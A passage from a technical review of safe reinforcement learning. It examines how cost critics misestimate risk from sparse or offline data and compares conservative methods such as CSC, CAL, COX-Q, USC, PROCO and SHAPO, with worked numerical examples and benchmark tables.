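The old failures may also differ from the ones the critic now needs to predict. An untrained robot hits hazards slowly and from odd angles, whereas a trained one passes close to them at speed. A critic that learned mostly from slow collisions may predict fast ones poorly. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the critic has to estimate costs for states and actions unlike those in its training data.

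A critic can have a low average training loss and still miss every violation. If one sample in 1,000 is a violation with a target of 1 and the rest have a target of 0, a critic that predicts 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.001. Recall, the share of costly steps that the critic identifies as costly, is a better measure. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* reaches the same conclusion with an example in which an unsafe action is missing from the data. The paper's safety margin cannot certify a budget tighter than the cost the model misses, so the relevant measure is recall in the states that the policy visits.

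Prioritised experience replay, a common remedy, trains more often on samples with large errors. Yang and colleagues object that it can only reuse violations already in the buffer, so it helps little when there are few. Ju and colleagues instead store safe and unsafe samples in separate buffers and draw a fixed proportion of every batch from each. They argue that the critic would otherwise overfit to the current stage of training and forget earlier kinds of failure.

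Sorting samples into separate buffers by outcome can distort the critic's predictions. Suppose that passing a hazard at speed ends in a skid one time in ten, and that skids go into the unsafe buffer and other passes into the safe one. If training draws each skid nine times as often as each safe pass, the critic trains on equal numbers of both and predicts a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Giving each skid a weight of 1/9 in the loss would restore the correct value, and nearly every batch would still contain unsafe samples. Without the weights, the critic overestimates the risk, which may be acceptable if a method only compares the prediction with a tuned threshold, but not if it compares the prediction with a budget.

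A safety filter also leaves gaps in the data, because when it replaces a risky action, the robot carries out the replacement and collects no data on what the original would have done. Ju and colleagues keep their filter on during training and penalise the distance between the policy's action and the filtered one, so the policy learns to propose actions that need little correction. This penalty still provides no evidence about the actions that the filter rejected, so if the filter wrongly rejects an action, training may never produce the data needed to correct the mistake.

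### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses this approach to train a navigation policy for ships in the Singapore Strait from about two years of vessel movements, because the policy can't be trained by trial and error with real tankers.

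The main difficulty is that the critic's training target, c + γQ̄(s′, a′), depends on an action a′ that the new policy chooses. If the record contains nothing like a′ in states like s′, no training sample determines the value of Q̄(s′, a′), so the network extrapolates. Suppose the recorded drivers made only small steering corrections near a hazard, between 0 and 0.2, and the cost fell from 3.0 to 2.0 over that range. A straight line would predict a cost of −2.0 for a steering value of 1.0, even though costs can't be negative and such a sharp turn might send the robot into another hazard. A neural network won't follow a straight line exactly, but nothing in the data prevents a similar error.

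An online agent would eventually try the sharp turn and correct the critic, but an offline agent never tries it, so the bias from preferring actions with low cost estimates remains.

Offline methods either make unseen actions look costly, usually with an extra term in the critic's loss, or avoid evaluating them. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid them by using implicit Q-learning, which trains two networks on recorded actions only. The target for Q̂_C(s, a) is c + γV̂_C(s′), so the method never needs to choose a′. V̂_C is trained to minimise

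|τ − 1{u < 0}| u²  with  u = Q̂_C(s, a) − V̂_C(s)

where 1{u < 0} is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ below 0.5, low-cost actions pull harder on V̂_C than high-cost ones. Take the earlier choice between driving straight through a hazard, at a cost of 2.91, and a detour that costs 0. If the recorded drivers chose each half the time, the average is 1.46, but τ = 0.3 gives 0.3 × 2.91, or 0.87. As τ gets smaller, V̂_C approaches the cost of the best recorded action.

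Brahmanage and Kumar compare several approaches on 21 tasks from a standard offline benchmark, where a normalised cost above 1 breaks the limit. A Lagrangian method had an average cost of 3.29, and a method that penalises the predicted values of unseen actions averaged 2.79. Copying the recorded episodes that met the limit, which requires no cost critic, averaged 0.75, with a normalised reward of 0.34. Their own method averaged 0.57, with a reward of 0.38. Copying safe episodes therefore achieved most of their method's cost reduction relative to the Lagrangian method.

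### A cost critic stopped early

Brahmanage and Kumar's budget-conditioned reachability gives the policy an extra input, the remaining budget δ. A critic first learns the lowest cost achievable from each state and action, ignoring reward. For each recorded step, the method then draws δ at random between the critic's prediction and the largest possible cost, and trains the policy on the step together with δ. The policy thus learns to imitate costly behaviour only when the budget is large enough.

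To find out how much the quality of the critic matters, Brahmanage and Kumar stopped its training at 20%, 50% and 80% of the usual number of updates. The table shows the resulting normalised costs, again with a limit of 1:

| Task | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Car, goal 2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
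| Hopper, speed | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Car, circle 1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| Car, circle 2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |

The paper's description of the effect as minor is fair for the first four tasks, where violations rose only slightly and only the hopper went over the limit, at 20%. But on the two circle tasks, every critic that stopped early led to a policy over the limit.

Three features of the method may explain why it often works despite a poor critic. The policy stays close to recorded actions, so it can't easily exploit the critic's errors on unseen actions. The critic is trained separately from the policy, and there is no multiplier that an underestimate of cost could drive to zero.

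An underestimate also has a gradual effect. Suppose the critic predicts 2.0 instead of 2.91 for the straight route, and the largest possible cost is 100. Training then wrongly pairs the straight route with budgets between 2.0 and 2.5, which are too small for it. About 0.5% of the random draws for that route fall in this range, and 2.5% of the draws for the detour fall below 2.5. If the two routes are equally common in the data, the straight route makes up about one in six of the examples with a budget under 2.5. The straight route's influence could be larger because training gives more weight to rewarding steps, but the policy does not switch to it completely.

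Finally, Brahmanage and Kumar set the budget at run time from measured cost, so the policy becomes more cautious when the robot incurs cost too quickly, whatever the critic predicted. At each step, they divide the cost still allowed by the number of steps left and convert this rate to the discounted scale, as for an episode budget. For a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, the budget δ starts at 2.5. If the robot has used 20 of its 25 unsafe steps by the halfway point, δ is 1.0, and if it has used 24, δ is 0.2.

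The experiment is a mild test, because stopping training early mainly leaves the predictions too low. The target network moves 0.5% of the way toward the current critic at each update and γ is 0.99, so the predicted level of a steady cost approaches its final value with a time constant of about 20,000 updates. Full training takes 100,000 updates. If the networks otherwise fit their targets well, the critic would have reached 63% of the correct level after 20% of training, 92% after 50% and 98% after 80%. A 2% shortfall is unlikely to explain why the cost on the first circle task was 1.72 after 80% of training and 0.50 after full training. Chance may have contributed, since the cost on that task also varied widely in the main experiments (0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.43).

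Another of their ablations suggests that the overall level of the critic's predictions does matter. Raising the cost critic's τ from 0.2 to 0.4 makes it predict higher costs, and this reduced the real cost on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, in which a ball-shaped robot has to run, the normalised cost rose from 0.07 to 3.79. Neither ablation tests a critic trained on data that lack violations.

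### Data with no violations

Records of dangerous tasks often contain little direct information about cost. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* deals with data in which each unsafe episode stops at its first violation, and it infers costs for the steps that led up to that violation. But if a careful operator intervenes before anything goes wrong, the record contains no violations, so every cost label is zero and every policy appears to be within budget.

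*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such data still contain states that are safe at the moment but lead inevitably to a violation. For example, a robot may be moving towards a wall too fast to stop when the operator steps in. The last recorded state is labelled safe, although the robot would have crashed without the intervention.

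Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations:

1. **Write a cost function.** A language model receives a description of the state variables and of the safety rule, and writes code that labels states as safe or unsafe. The instructions ask for a stricter rule than the real one, so that states near a violation also count as unsafe.
2. **Check it.** The code must flag every example in a small set of at most 100 real unsafe samples, if these are available. It must also flag a moderate share of the safe data, within a chosen range. If it fails either check, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
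3. **Simulate.** Several models of the robot's dynamics learn from the safe data. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts in these models with some added noise, and PROCO keeps only the simulated trajectories that reach an unsafe label.
4. **Train.** The safety critic learns from both real and simulated data, and for simulated steps it uses the most dangerous next state that any of the models predicts. The reward critic and the policy update use only real data.

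The stricter rule shortens the simulations. Errors in a learned model accumulate from step to step, so a violation three steps away is easier to predict than one 20 steps away.

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets, keeping 100 unsafe samples per task for the check in step 2. They counted a normalised cost of up to 1 as safe, although the formal aim was zero. Copying the remaining data gave an average cost of 4.44 and was not safe on any task, so imitating only safe steps does not make a policy safe. They then added PROCO to three existing offline methods:

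| Method | Average cost | With PROCO | Safe tasks | With PROCO | Average reward | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

PROCO greatly improves safety but also greatly reduces reward. On the car's two button tasks, FISOR with PROCO stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward. Some of the loss was unavoidable because the reward had come from unsafe behaviour. Xue and colleagues' comparison with a version of FISOR trained on plenty of unsafe data gives a better indication of how much of the rest was avoidable. In a task where a four-legged robot follows a circle between two boundaries, PROCO had no violations and performed about as well as that version. It also almost never classified a state as safe when that version's critic classified it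 as unsafe.

PROCO became markedly less safe when Xue and colleagues removed the dynamics models and relied on the written cost function alone. Safety also fell when they dropped the request for a stricter rule or the checks on the code. As they put more of the real violations back into the data, PROCO's advantage over plain FISOR narrowed. With all of them restored, PROCO had lower cost than FISOR but also somewhat lower reward.

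PROCO replaces missing violations with a written description of what is dangerous, so it needs state variables whose meaning is known and a safety rule that covers the relevant hazards. If the description leaves out a hazard and the 100 unsafe samples contain no example of it, the hazard has no cost in the generated data, and the critic can still predict zero cost for it.

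## Deliberately cautious critics and what they give up

If a critic tends to predict too little cost, a designer can raise its predictions. This conservative critic prevents some violations that would occur with an ordinary critic, but it also discourages some safe behaviour. How much reward the agent loses depends on where the critic adds the extra cost and whether that addition shrinks as the agent learns.

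### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the robot has taken one route 1,000 times. The route usually costs nothing, but one time in ten a moving obstacle blocks the way and the trip costs 20. The average cost of 2.0 is well established, but any single trip may cost 20, and more data won't change that. For a second route, which the robot has never taken, three critics predict costs of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The average is again 2.0, but here the spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, which a few trips would resolve.

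Tail measures such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which WCSAC constrains, guard against the blocked trips on the first route. They are unreliable for the second route, because a single critic may predict a narrow range of costs for a route missing from its training data. Disagreement among critics doesn't reveal the blocked trips on the first route, because once the critics have learned that route's average cost, they all predict 2.0, even though the blocked trips cost 20.

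Risk aversion can keep an agent from correcting errors in its cost estimates. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two paths to the goal. A guard occasionally appears on the short path and pushes the cost far above the limit, while the long path has a fixed cost within the limit. The short path has a lower average cost, so an agent that ignores risk takes it. A risk-averse agent should take the long path, but when the guard appeared rarely enough, the risk-averse algorithm WCSAC took neither. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which kept the agent from exploring that path and correcting the estimate.

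Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), still limits the tail cost of the policy it learns but collects data with a separate, optimistic policy. Several critics each predict the quantiles of the cumulative cost, and ORAC replaces each quantile with

(mean across critics) − β × (standard deviation across critics)

so a path on which the critics disagree looks cheaper than their average prediction. The exploring policy uses an optimistic estimate of reward too. ORAC found the long path in the maze, and McCarthy and colleagues report a better balance of reward and cost than WCSAC's on two point-robot tasks and in a simulation of building energy management. The drawback is that the agent deliberately visits places where the cost critic may be badly wrong, so its costs during data collection can exceed the limit.

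### CSC: raising the predicted risk of the policy's own actions

The conservative safety critic (CSC), which Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure and is meant to overestimate it. Its training loss is

½ E[ (Q̂_C(s, a) − y)² ] + ν ( E_data[ Q̂_C(s, a) ] − E_policy[ Q̂_C(s, a) ] )

where y is the usual bootstrapped target. The second part lowers the predictions for recorded actions and raises those for the actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. The weight ν sets the strength. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions. CSC reverses the sign.

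For a lookup table and a fixed target, the loss is smallest when

Q̂_C(s, a) = y + ν ( π(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1 )

where p(a|s) is the share of the recorded actions in state s that are a. Suppose the policy takes the straight route 80% of the time, but the data contain it only 20% of the time. At ν = 0.05, CSC adds 0.15 to the predicted risk of the straight route and subtracts 0.0375 from that of the detour. Averaged over the policy's choices, the prediction rises by about 0.11. But if the detour's true risk is 0.05, its prediction is now only 0.0125. CSC is therefore cautious on average and not necessarily for each action, which matters because it also screens single actions against a threshold.

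When the policy and the data match, the ratio is 1 and the extra caution disappears. Screening makes this match harder to reach because the agent runs only the actions that pass. The policy keeps proposing rejected actions, but they rarely appear in the data, so the loss keeps raising their predicted risk. An action that the critic wrongly rejects can therefore become increasingly hard to try.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Each method had four training runs, with an allowed failure probability of 0.03 per episode. CSC cut the failure rate during training by up to half compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher reward. CPO and an ensemble-based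 safety critic also eventually reached almost no failures, but much later than CSC. CSC adds both a cautious critic and action screening to a CPO-style update, so its lead over CPO is weak evidence about the critic alone, and the ensemble is the closer comparison.

A stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed the growth of reward. Failures generally dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes, but quite a few occurred before then, even with the threshold at zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these early failures to the large approximation error of a critic with little training, which their bound on the failure probability does not capture precisely. They also accept that an agent that learns online from a failure signal alone cannot avoid failing entirely, because it has to fail a few times to learn what to avoid.

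### CAL: a margin based on disagreement

CAL, short for Conservative Augmented Lagrangian, is the off-policy method of Wu and colleagues. It trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and replaces the cost estimate with an upper bound:

Q̂_UCB(s, a) = mean + k × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the critics' predictions for that state and action, and k sets the degree of caution. These predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful, so the margin should be largest where data are scarce.

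Suppose four critics predict costs of 1.9, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.7 for the current policy, and the limit is 2.5. The mean is 2.30 and the standard deviation is 0.29. After more training, the critics predict 2.25, 2.28, 2.32 and 2.35. The mean is the same, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.04.

| k | Estimate early on | Against the limit | Estimate after more data | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
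| 0 | 2.30 | within | 2.30 | within |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | within | 2.32 | within |
| 1 | 2.59 | over | 2.34 | within |
| 2 | 2.88 | over | 2.38 | within |

Early in training, while the critics disagree, CAL's upper bound on the cost exceeds the limit only if k is above 0.69. CAL uses this bound to update both the policy and the multiplier, so the multiplier falls at k = 0.5 and rises at k = 1. If the true cost is 2.8, equivalent to 28 unsafe steps per episode, k = 0.5 allows a violation. If the true cost is 2.3, the policy is safe, but k = 1 penalises it until the critics agree.

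The margin can't correct an error that all the critics share. Suppose none of them has trained on a particular hazard, and they predict costs of 0.09, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12 for a route whose true cost is 2.91. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.012, so a margin of two standard deviations (k = 2) adds only 0.024 to the estimate.

The other half of CAL, the augmented Lagrangian, is meant to shrink the margin. It adjusts the policy's weight on cost immediately, by adding κ times the estimate minus the limit to the multiplier λ. With λ = 1, κ = 10 and a limit of 2.5, an estimate of 2.59 gives a weight of 1.9, an estimate of 2.45 gives 0.5, and an estimate of 2.4 or below gives zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, if κ is large enough, the combined speed at which the policy and the multiplier change keeps falling near a local optimum. The policy then stays in one region, new data accumulate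 there, and the critics' estimates converge. On the button task PointButton2 and the one-legged Hopper, the disagreement between critics fell towards zero and the upper bound approached the true cost.

Wu and colleagues compared values of k from 0 to 2 on those two tasks and the car's first button task. A larger k generally lowered the cost in both training and testing, but too large a value also limited reward. At k = 0, which removes the margin, the policy never settled within the limit on the two button tasks. CAL with k = 0.5 had fewer violations during training than a version with a much larger k but no augmented Lagrangian, so extra caution did not make up for the loss of stable updates. Setting κ too high slowed the growth of reward.

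Wu and colleagues ran their main tests on nine tasks, with six training runs on each, and used k = 0.5 for every task except one pushing task, where they used 0.8. CAL clearly outperformed WCSAC and two other off-policy methods when data were limited, and matched the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples. They also ran CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the policy could change only once a week and had to meet each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target for 17.3% of advertisers, compared with 19.5% for the next-best method, and brought in more payments (226 against 96 on a normalised scale).

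CAL's caution is sensitive to how often its critics are updated. Wu and colleagues made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks. Li and colleagues found that with sparse costs of 0 or 1, this quickly made the policy too cautious to earn reward, so they used one update per step in their comparison.

### COX-Q: dropping the lowest predictions

Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, combines cautious cost learning with limits on exploration. Each of its five critics predicts quantiles of the cumulative cost. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all the critics, sorts them and drops the lowest before computing the training target.

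Suppose two critics predict quantiles of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 0, 2, 3, 7. The average of all eight is 2.5, and truncating the two zeros raises it to 3.3. This correction is sensible if the zeros are errors. But if the robot really avoids every hazard in a quarter of its episodes, the zeros are right, and dropping them overstates the cost however much data the agent collects. CAL's margin shrinks as the critics come to agree, whereas truncation removes the lowest predictions whether they are mistaken or reflect lucky outcomes.

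Li and colleagues warn that truncation, which drops low predictions of cost, can suppress learning when costs are sparse, and they use it only on tasks with a speed limit. They keep every cost quantile on navigation and driving tasks, and on navigation tasks they train the policy on a tail estimate, as WCSAC does.

Like ORAC, COX-Q explores with an optimistic policy. When the predicted cost exceeds the limit, it changes the direction of exploration so that the optimistic estimates of reward and cost don't get worse. It also limits the size of the step. If the limit is 2.5, the critics predict a cost of 2.3 and each unit of step adds 0.1, the largest step allowed is 2 units. If the true cost is already 2.8, the rule still allows 2 units, and the violation grows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not control costs effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early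 in training.

On the speed-limit tasks, with ten training runs per method, COX-Q's test costs quickly fell almost to zero, and its costs during data collection stayed near or below the limit. The paper gives this limit as 5 in its main text and 25 in its appendix. Removing the exploration rules made little difference on the navigation tasks, where the exploration directions for reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps.

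The driving experiments separate data collection from testing most clearly. A simulated car had to overtake on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, or do the same at a T-junction. Each unsafe event cost 10, and the limit was 0.01 per episode. Each method had a single training run of 512,000 steps and then 2,000 test episodes. The cells below give the number of collisions and off-road events during data collection, then the number of unsafe test episodes (including serious traffic violations), then the number of test episodes in which the car ran out of time:

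| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy PID Lagrangian | 3,697 / 430 / 0 | 4,969 / 214 / 0 | 5,513 / 289 / 0 |
| SAC-Lag | 1,570 / 196 / 2 | 1,755 / 53 / 0 | 1,965 / 81 / 0 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 193 / 1 | 739 / 24 / 1 | 1,675 / 36 / 17 |
| ORAC with pooled quantiles | 3,215 / 100 / 887 | 3,589 / 19 / 12 | 3,837 / 33 / 86 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 103 / 0 | 1,123 / 14 / 0 | 1,794 / 21 / 5 |

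CAL had the fewest unsafe events during data collection in all three scenarios, but COX-Q was safer than CAL in testing. ORAC had at least about twice as many unsafe events as COX-Q during data collection, yet its final policy failed to finish overtaking in 44% of test episodes. Running out of time adds no cost, so the cost critic rates a car that never overtakes as perfectly safe. The limit allows one unsafe episode in 1,000, and no method came close to meeting it. Even COX-Q's best result, 14 in 2,000, is seven times that rate. Each method had only one training run, so small differences in the table could be chance. COX-Q dropped no cost quantiles on these tasks, so the results are no evidence that truncation helps.

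### USC: caution where data are thin or cost is high

Bethell and colleagues argue that a conservative critic does harm when it raises the predicted cost everywhere. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) multiplies the conservative part of the loss by a weight for each sample:

ũ = log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

The number u measures how strongly the critic's weights depend on that one sample:

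u = gᵀ ( Σ g_i g_iᵀ + δI )⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights, the sum runs over the training batch, and δI is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. If 50 samples in the batch have the same gradient, u is about 0.02 for each of them. If a sample has no counterpart, u is close to 1. The weight is then 0.02 for a familiar sample with low predicted cost and up to 1.39 for an isolated one with high predicted cost, a difference of about 70 times.

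The critic's loss is

½ ( Q̂_C(s, a) − y )² + ½ ũ ( z(a) − log Σ exp z(a′) )

where z is the predicted cost after rescaling to mean zero and unit variance, and the sum runs over random alternative actions a′. Minimising it raises the predicted cost of the alternatives relative to the recorded action. (The published formula has the opposite sign in the second part, which would make untried actions look cheaper. The version above follows the paper's description.) The weight ũ depends on the recorded action, so a state in which the robot has taken one action many times gets little extra caution, even about actions it has never taken there.

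A second step, called refinement, is meant to remove caution that is no longer needed. USC picks the most uncertain samples and trains the critic towards a cost interpolated from their nearest well-predicted neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 2, the target is 0.5. The update is kept small by limiting how far the predictions may move. Interpolation assumes that cost varies smoothly, which is false near a narrow hazard. If all the neighbours lie outside the hazard, the target is 0 and refinement removes caution that was justified.

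### What uniform caution does to the policy update

Bethell and colleagues measured three kinds of error in their cost maps of CarGoal2, the harder car goal task:

| Error | Plain safety critic | CSC | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost gradient | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 1.95 ± 1.37 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Contrast between hazardous and safe areas | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
| Concentration of predicted hazards | 2.50 ± 0.67 | 3.02 ± 0.27 | 2.16 ± 0.26 |

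CSC had the smallest contrast error but by far the largest gradient error, and the gradient determines which way the policy moves. Suppose the straight route through a hazard brings 2 more reward than the detour. With a correct critic, the policy prefers the detour once the multiplier λ exceeds 0.69. If a cautious critic instead predicts a cost of 4.5 for the straight route and 4.0 for the detour, the difference is only 0.5, and λ has to exceed 4. At λ = 1, the policy would therefore send the robot through the hazard even though the critic overestimates both costs. If the critic's predictions are also used to update λ, the overestimates raise it, and the policy then gives up reward everywhere. The map errors are only indirect evidence of this effect, because the map shows how cost changes with the robot's position, while the policy update depends on how cost changes with the action.

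The six tasks in the main comparison were four car tasks, a robot arm that had to reach a point without moving too fast or jerkily, and the two-legged half-cheetah with a speed limit. Each method had five training runs. RCPO is a Lagrangian method that subtracts weighted cost from the reward, and DDPG is the unconstrained algorithm underneath. The cells give the average reward per training episode, then the average cost with its spread. The budget is in brackets:

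| Method | Goal 1 (1) | Goal 2 (5) | Button 1 (5) | Button 2 (5) | Arm (5) | Half-cheetah (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 6.57 / 1.05 ± 0.39 | 8.74 / 5.36 ± 1.47 | 6.20 / 9.50 ± 3.01 | 7.51 / 10.30 ± 3.32 | −4.36 / 8.19 ± 7.70 | 5.71 / 21.82 ± 23.20 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.48 / 1.14 ± 0.51 | 5.88 / 4.94 ± 2.27 | 2.49 / 4.50 ± 4.26 | 1.30 / 3.40 ± 4.77 | −1.43 / 3.45 ± 3.12 | 4.69 / 0.36 ± 0.35 |
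| CPO | 6.40 / 1.21 ± 0.51 | 8.74 / 5.08 ± 1.26 | 5.99 / 7.47 ± 2.62 | 7.56 / 9.05 ± 2.80 | 1.80 / 4.24 ± 1.70 | 3.69 / 1.71 ± 1.93 |
| RCPO | 6.56 / 1.02 ± 0.40 | 8.28 / 5.13 ± 1.71 | 4.21 / 5.46 ± 3.35 | 3.67 / 4.58 ± 3.72 | −0.77 / 3.84 ± 2.36 | 6.28 / 0.94 ± 0.84 |
| Plain safety critic | 6.60 / 1.02 ± 0.37 | 7.54 / 5.65 ± 2.00 | 5.12 / 5.96 ± 2.68 | 2.48 / 4.04 ± 4.46 | 1.98 / 3.18 ± 1.05 | 3.19 / 0.32 ± 0.63 |
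| CSC | 6.56 / 1.03 ± 0.39 | 8.65 / 5.28 ± 1.44 | 5.48 / 5.57 ± 2.63 | 6.45 / 6.49 ± 3.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 ± 3.07 | 4.13 / 2.71 ± 5.70 |
| USC, no refinement | 6.56 / 1.06 ± 0.41 | 8.74 / 5.53 ± 1.43 | 6.31 / 6.37 ± 2.05 | 7.49 / 8.02 ± 2.52 | 0.55 / 3.34 ± 1.36 | 6.64 / 0.62 ± 0.51 |
| USC | 6.55 / 0.96 ± 0.33 | 8.84 / 5.05 ± 1.27 | 6.38 / 6.02 ± 2.13 | 7.69 / 6.32 ± 2.23 | 3.92 / 3.20 ± 1.11 | 3.76 / 0.20 ± 0.40 |

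USC earned the most reward on both button tasks, but it exceeded the cost budget on both, as well as on the half-cheetah and, narrowly, on Goal 2. Bethell and colleagues report that USC reduced violations by about 40% relative to the unconstrained agent. Compared with the plain safety critic, USC's cost was 11% lower on Goal 2, slightly higher on Button 1 and 56% higher on Button 2, where the plain critic earned a third as much reward as USC.

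After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each method ten more times as a deployment test:

| Method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Arm | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 7.90 / 3.10 ± 4.11 | 9.13 / 41.80 ± 40.59 | 5.36 / 71.40 ± 126.01 | 9.09 / 31.30 ± 24.58 | 4.74 / 3.09 ± 1.22 | 9.24 / 69.80 ± 27.32 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.50 / 4.60 ± 7.00 | 8.73 / 25.10 ± 16.59 | 0.07 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 3.68 / 2.61 ± 1.73 | 5.21 / 0.20 ± 0.40 |
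| CPO | 6.76 / 7.80 ± 11.74 | 8.04 / 21.50 ± 20.41 | 6.22 / 43.70 ± 64.24 | 7.73 / 47.30 ± 84.94 | 4.80 / 2.80 ± 1.17 | 6.57 / 10.90 ± 3.59 |
| RCPO | 6.74 / 2.40 ± 4.98 | 8.02 / 33.20 ± 53.33 | −0.01 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | −5.30 / 101.80 ± 147.89 | 4.72 / 2.53 ± 1.61 | 9.48 / 0.80 ± 1.17 |
| Plain safety critic | 7.57 / 4.80 ± 5.93 | 11.48 / 31.20 ± 33.28 | 2.63 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 4.81 / 3.12 ± 1.09 | 6.91 / 0.50 ± 0.92 |
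| CSC | 7.21 / 2.00 ± 6.00 | 9.44 / 27.00 ± 17.49 | 3.96 / 7.90 ± 15.93 | 6.33 / 14.10 ± 17.39 | 4.78 / 2.98 ± 1.17 | 8.66 / 16.00 ± 10.11 |
| USC, no refinement | 5.79 / 2.60 ± 5.66 | 9.38 / 26.30 ± 26.71 | 7.65 / 22.20 ± 25.96 | 9.59 / 24.00 ± 41.23 | 4.78 / 2.97 ± 1.75 | 5.74 / 0.60 ± 0.49 |
| USC | 7.19 / 0.70 ± 2.10 | 9.48 / 20.30 ± 24.63 | 6.41 / 15.90 ± 28.40 | 8.51 / 13.60 ± 13.71 | 4.78 / 2.45 ± 1.25 | 5.44 / 0.20 ± 0.40 |

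Cost alone is misleading on the button tasks, because the methods with zero cost mostly failed to complete them. The plain safety critic and PID Lagrangian had zero cost on both tasks. PID Lagrangian never succeeded on either, while the plain safety critic succeeded in half of its runs on Button 1 and never pressed the right button on Button 2. CSC succeeded in 70% of runs on Button 1 and 80% on Button 2, and USC and CPO succeeded in every run on both.

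On Goal 2, CSC's cost is 5.28 in training and 27.00 in deployment, although the task and budget are the same. The most likely explanation is a change of unit. The appendix sets the cost of a hazard contact at 0.2, but the deployment costs on the car tasks are all consistent with whole-number costs in each run, as they would be if each contact counted as 1. If so, CSC's 27.00 contacts correspond to a cost of 5.40, close to the training figure, and the budget of 5 corresponds to 25 contacts. USC and CPO would then be within the budget on Goal 2, and CSC slightly over it. Without the conversion, every method's cost would be at least four times the budget. The conversion does not fully explain DDPG's increase, since its deployment cost of 41.80 converts to 8.4, well above its training cost of 5.36.

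Ten runs are too few to rank the methods on cost. On Goal 1, CSC's mean of 2.00 with a spread of 6.00 is possible only if one run had a cost of 20 and the other nine had none. USC's mean of 0.70 with a spread of 2.10 likewise means that one run had a cost of 7 and the rest had none. USC's apparent threefold advantage therefore comes from one bad run for each method. On Goal 2, the gap of 6.7 between CSC and USC is smaller than its standard error of about 10. The difference in success rates on the button tasks is better evidence that uniform caution reduces task performance. USC also takes longer to train, at 20 hours per run on Goal 2 against 10 for the other methods.

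### SHAPO: caution in the policy update

A designer can also leave the critic's predictions alone and make the policy update cautious. *SHAPO*, by Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), starts from the idea that the policy's own weights are uncertain when data are scarce. At each update, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the usual objective, which combines the reward and cost advantages.
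2. Find the small change in the policy's weights that makes the objective worst, within a KL divergence of δ from the current policy.
3. Compute the gradient again at those worse weights.
4. Apply this second gradient to the original weights.

Mani and colleagues calculate the effect for a single state in which the policy follows a normal distribution. At δ = 0.005, the update for a rare action, three standard deviations from the mean, is 30% larger than usual if the action has a negative advantage and 24% smaller if it has a positive one. At δ = 0.0001, the setting that most often worked best in their experiments, the same formula changes the update by only about 4% in either direction.

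SHAPO still computes the advantage from the critics. If the cost critic underestimates the cost of a hazard, a rare action that leads into it may have a positive advantage, and SHAPO then takes a slightly smaller step towards the hazard instead of a step away from it. A negative advantage can also result from low reward rather than high cost, so some of the caution is unrelated to safety.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several on-policy methods, including CPO and PID Lagrangian, and tested them on two point-robot tasks and two walking robots, with five training runs each. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both on every task. It also made episodes with very high cost rarer on the walking robots, which the baselines did not do consistently. On the point robot's goal task, it increased the time per run from 85 to 100 minutes. However, Mani and colleagues tuned SHAPO's two extra settings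 for these tasks while keeping the baselines' settings fixed, which may account for part of the gain.

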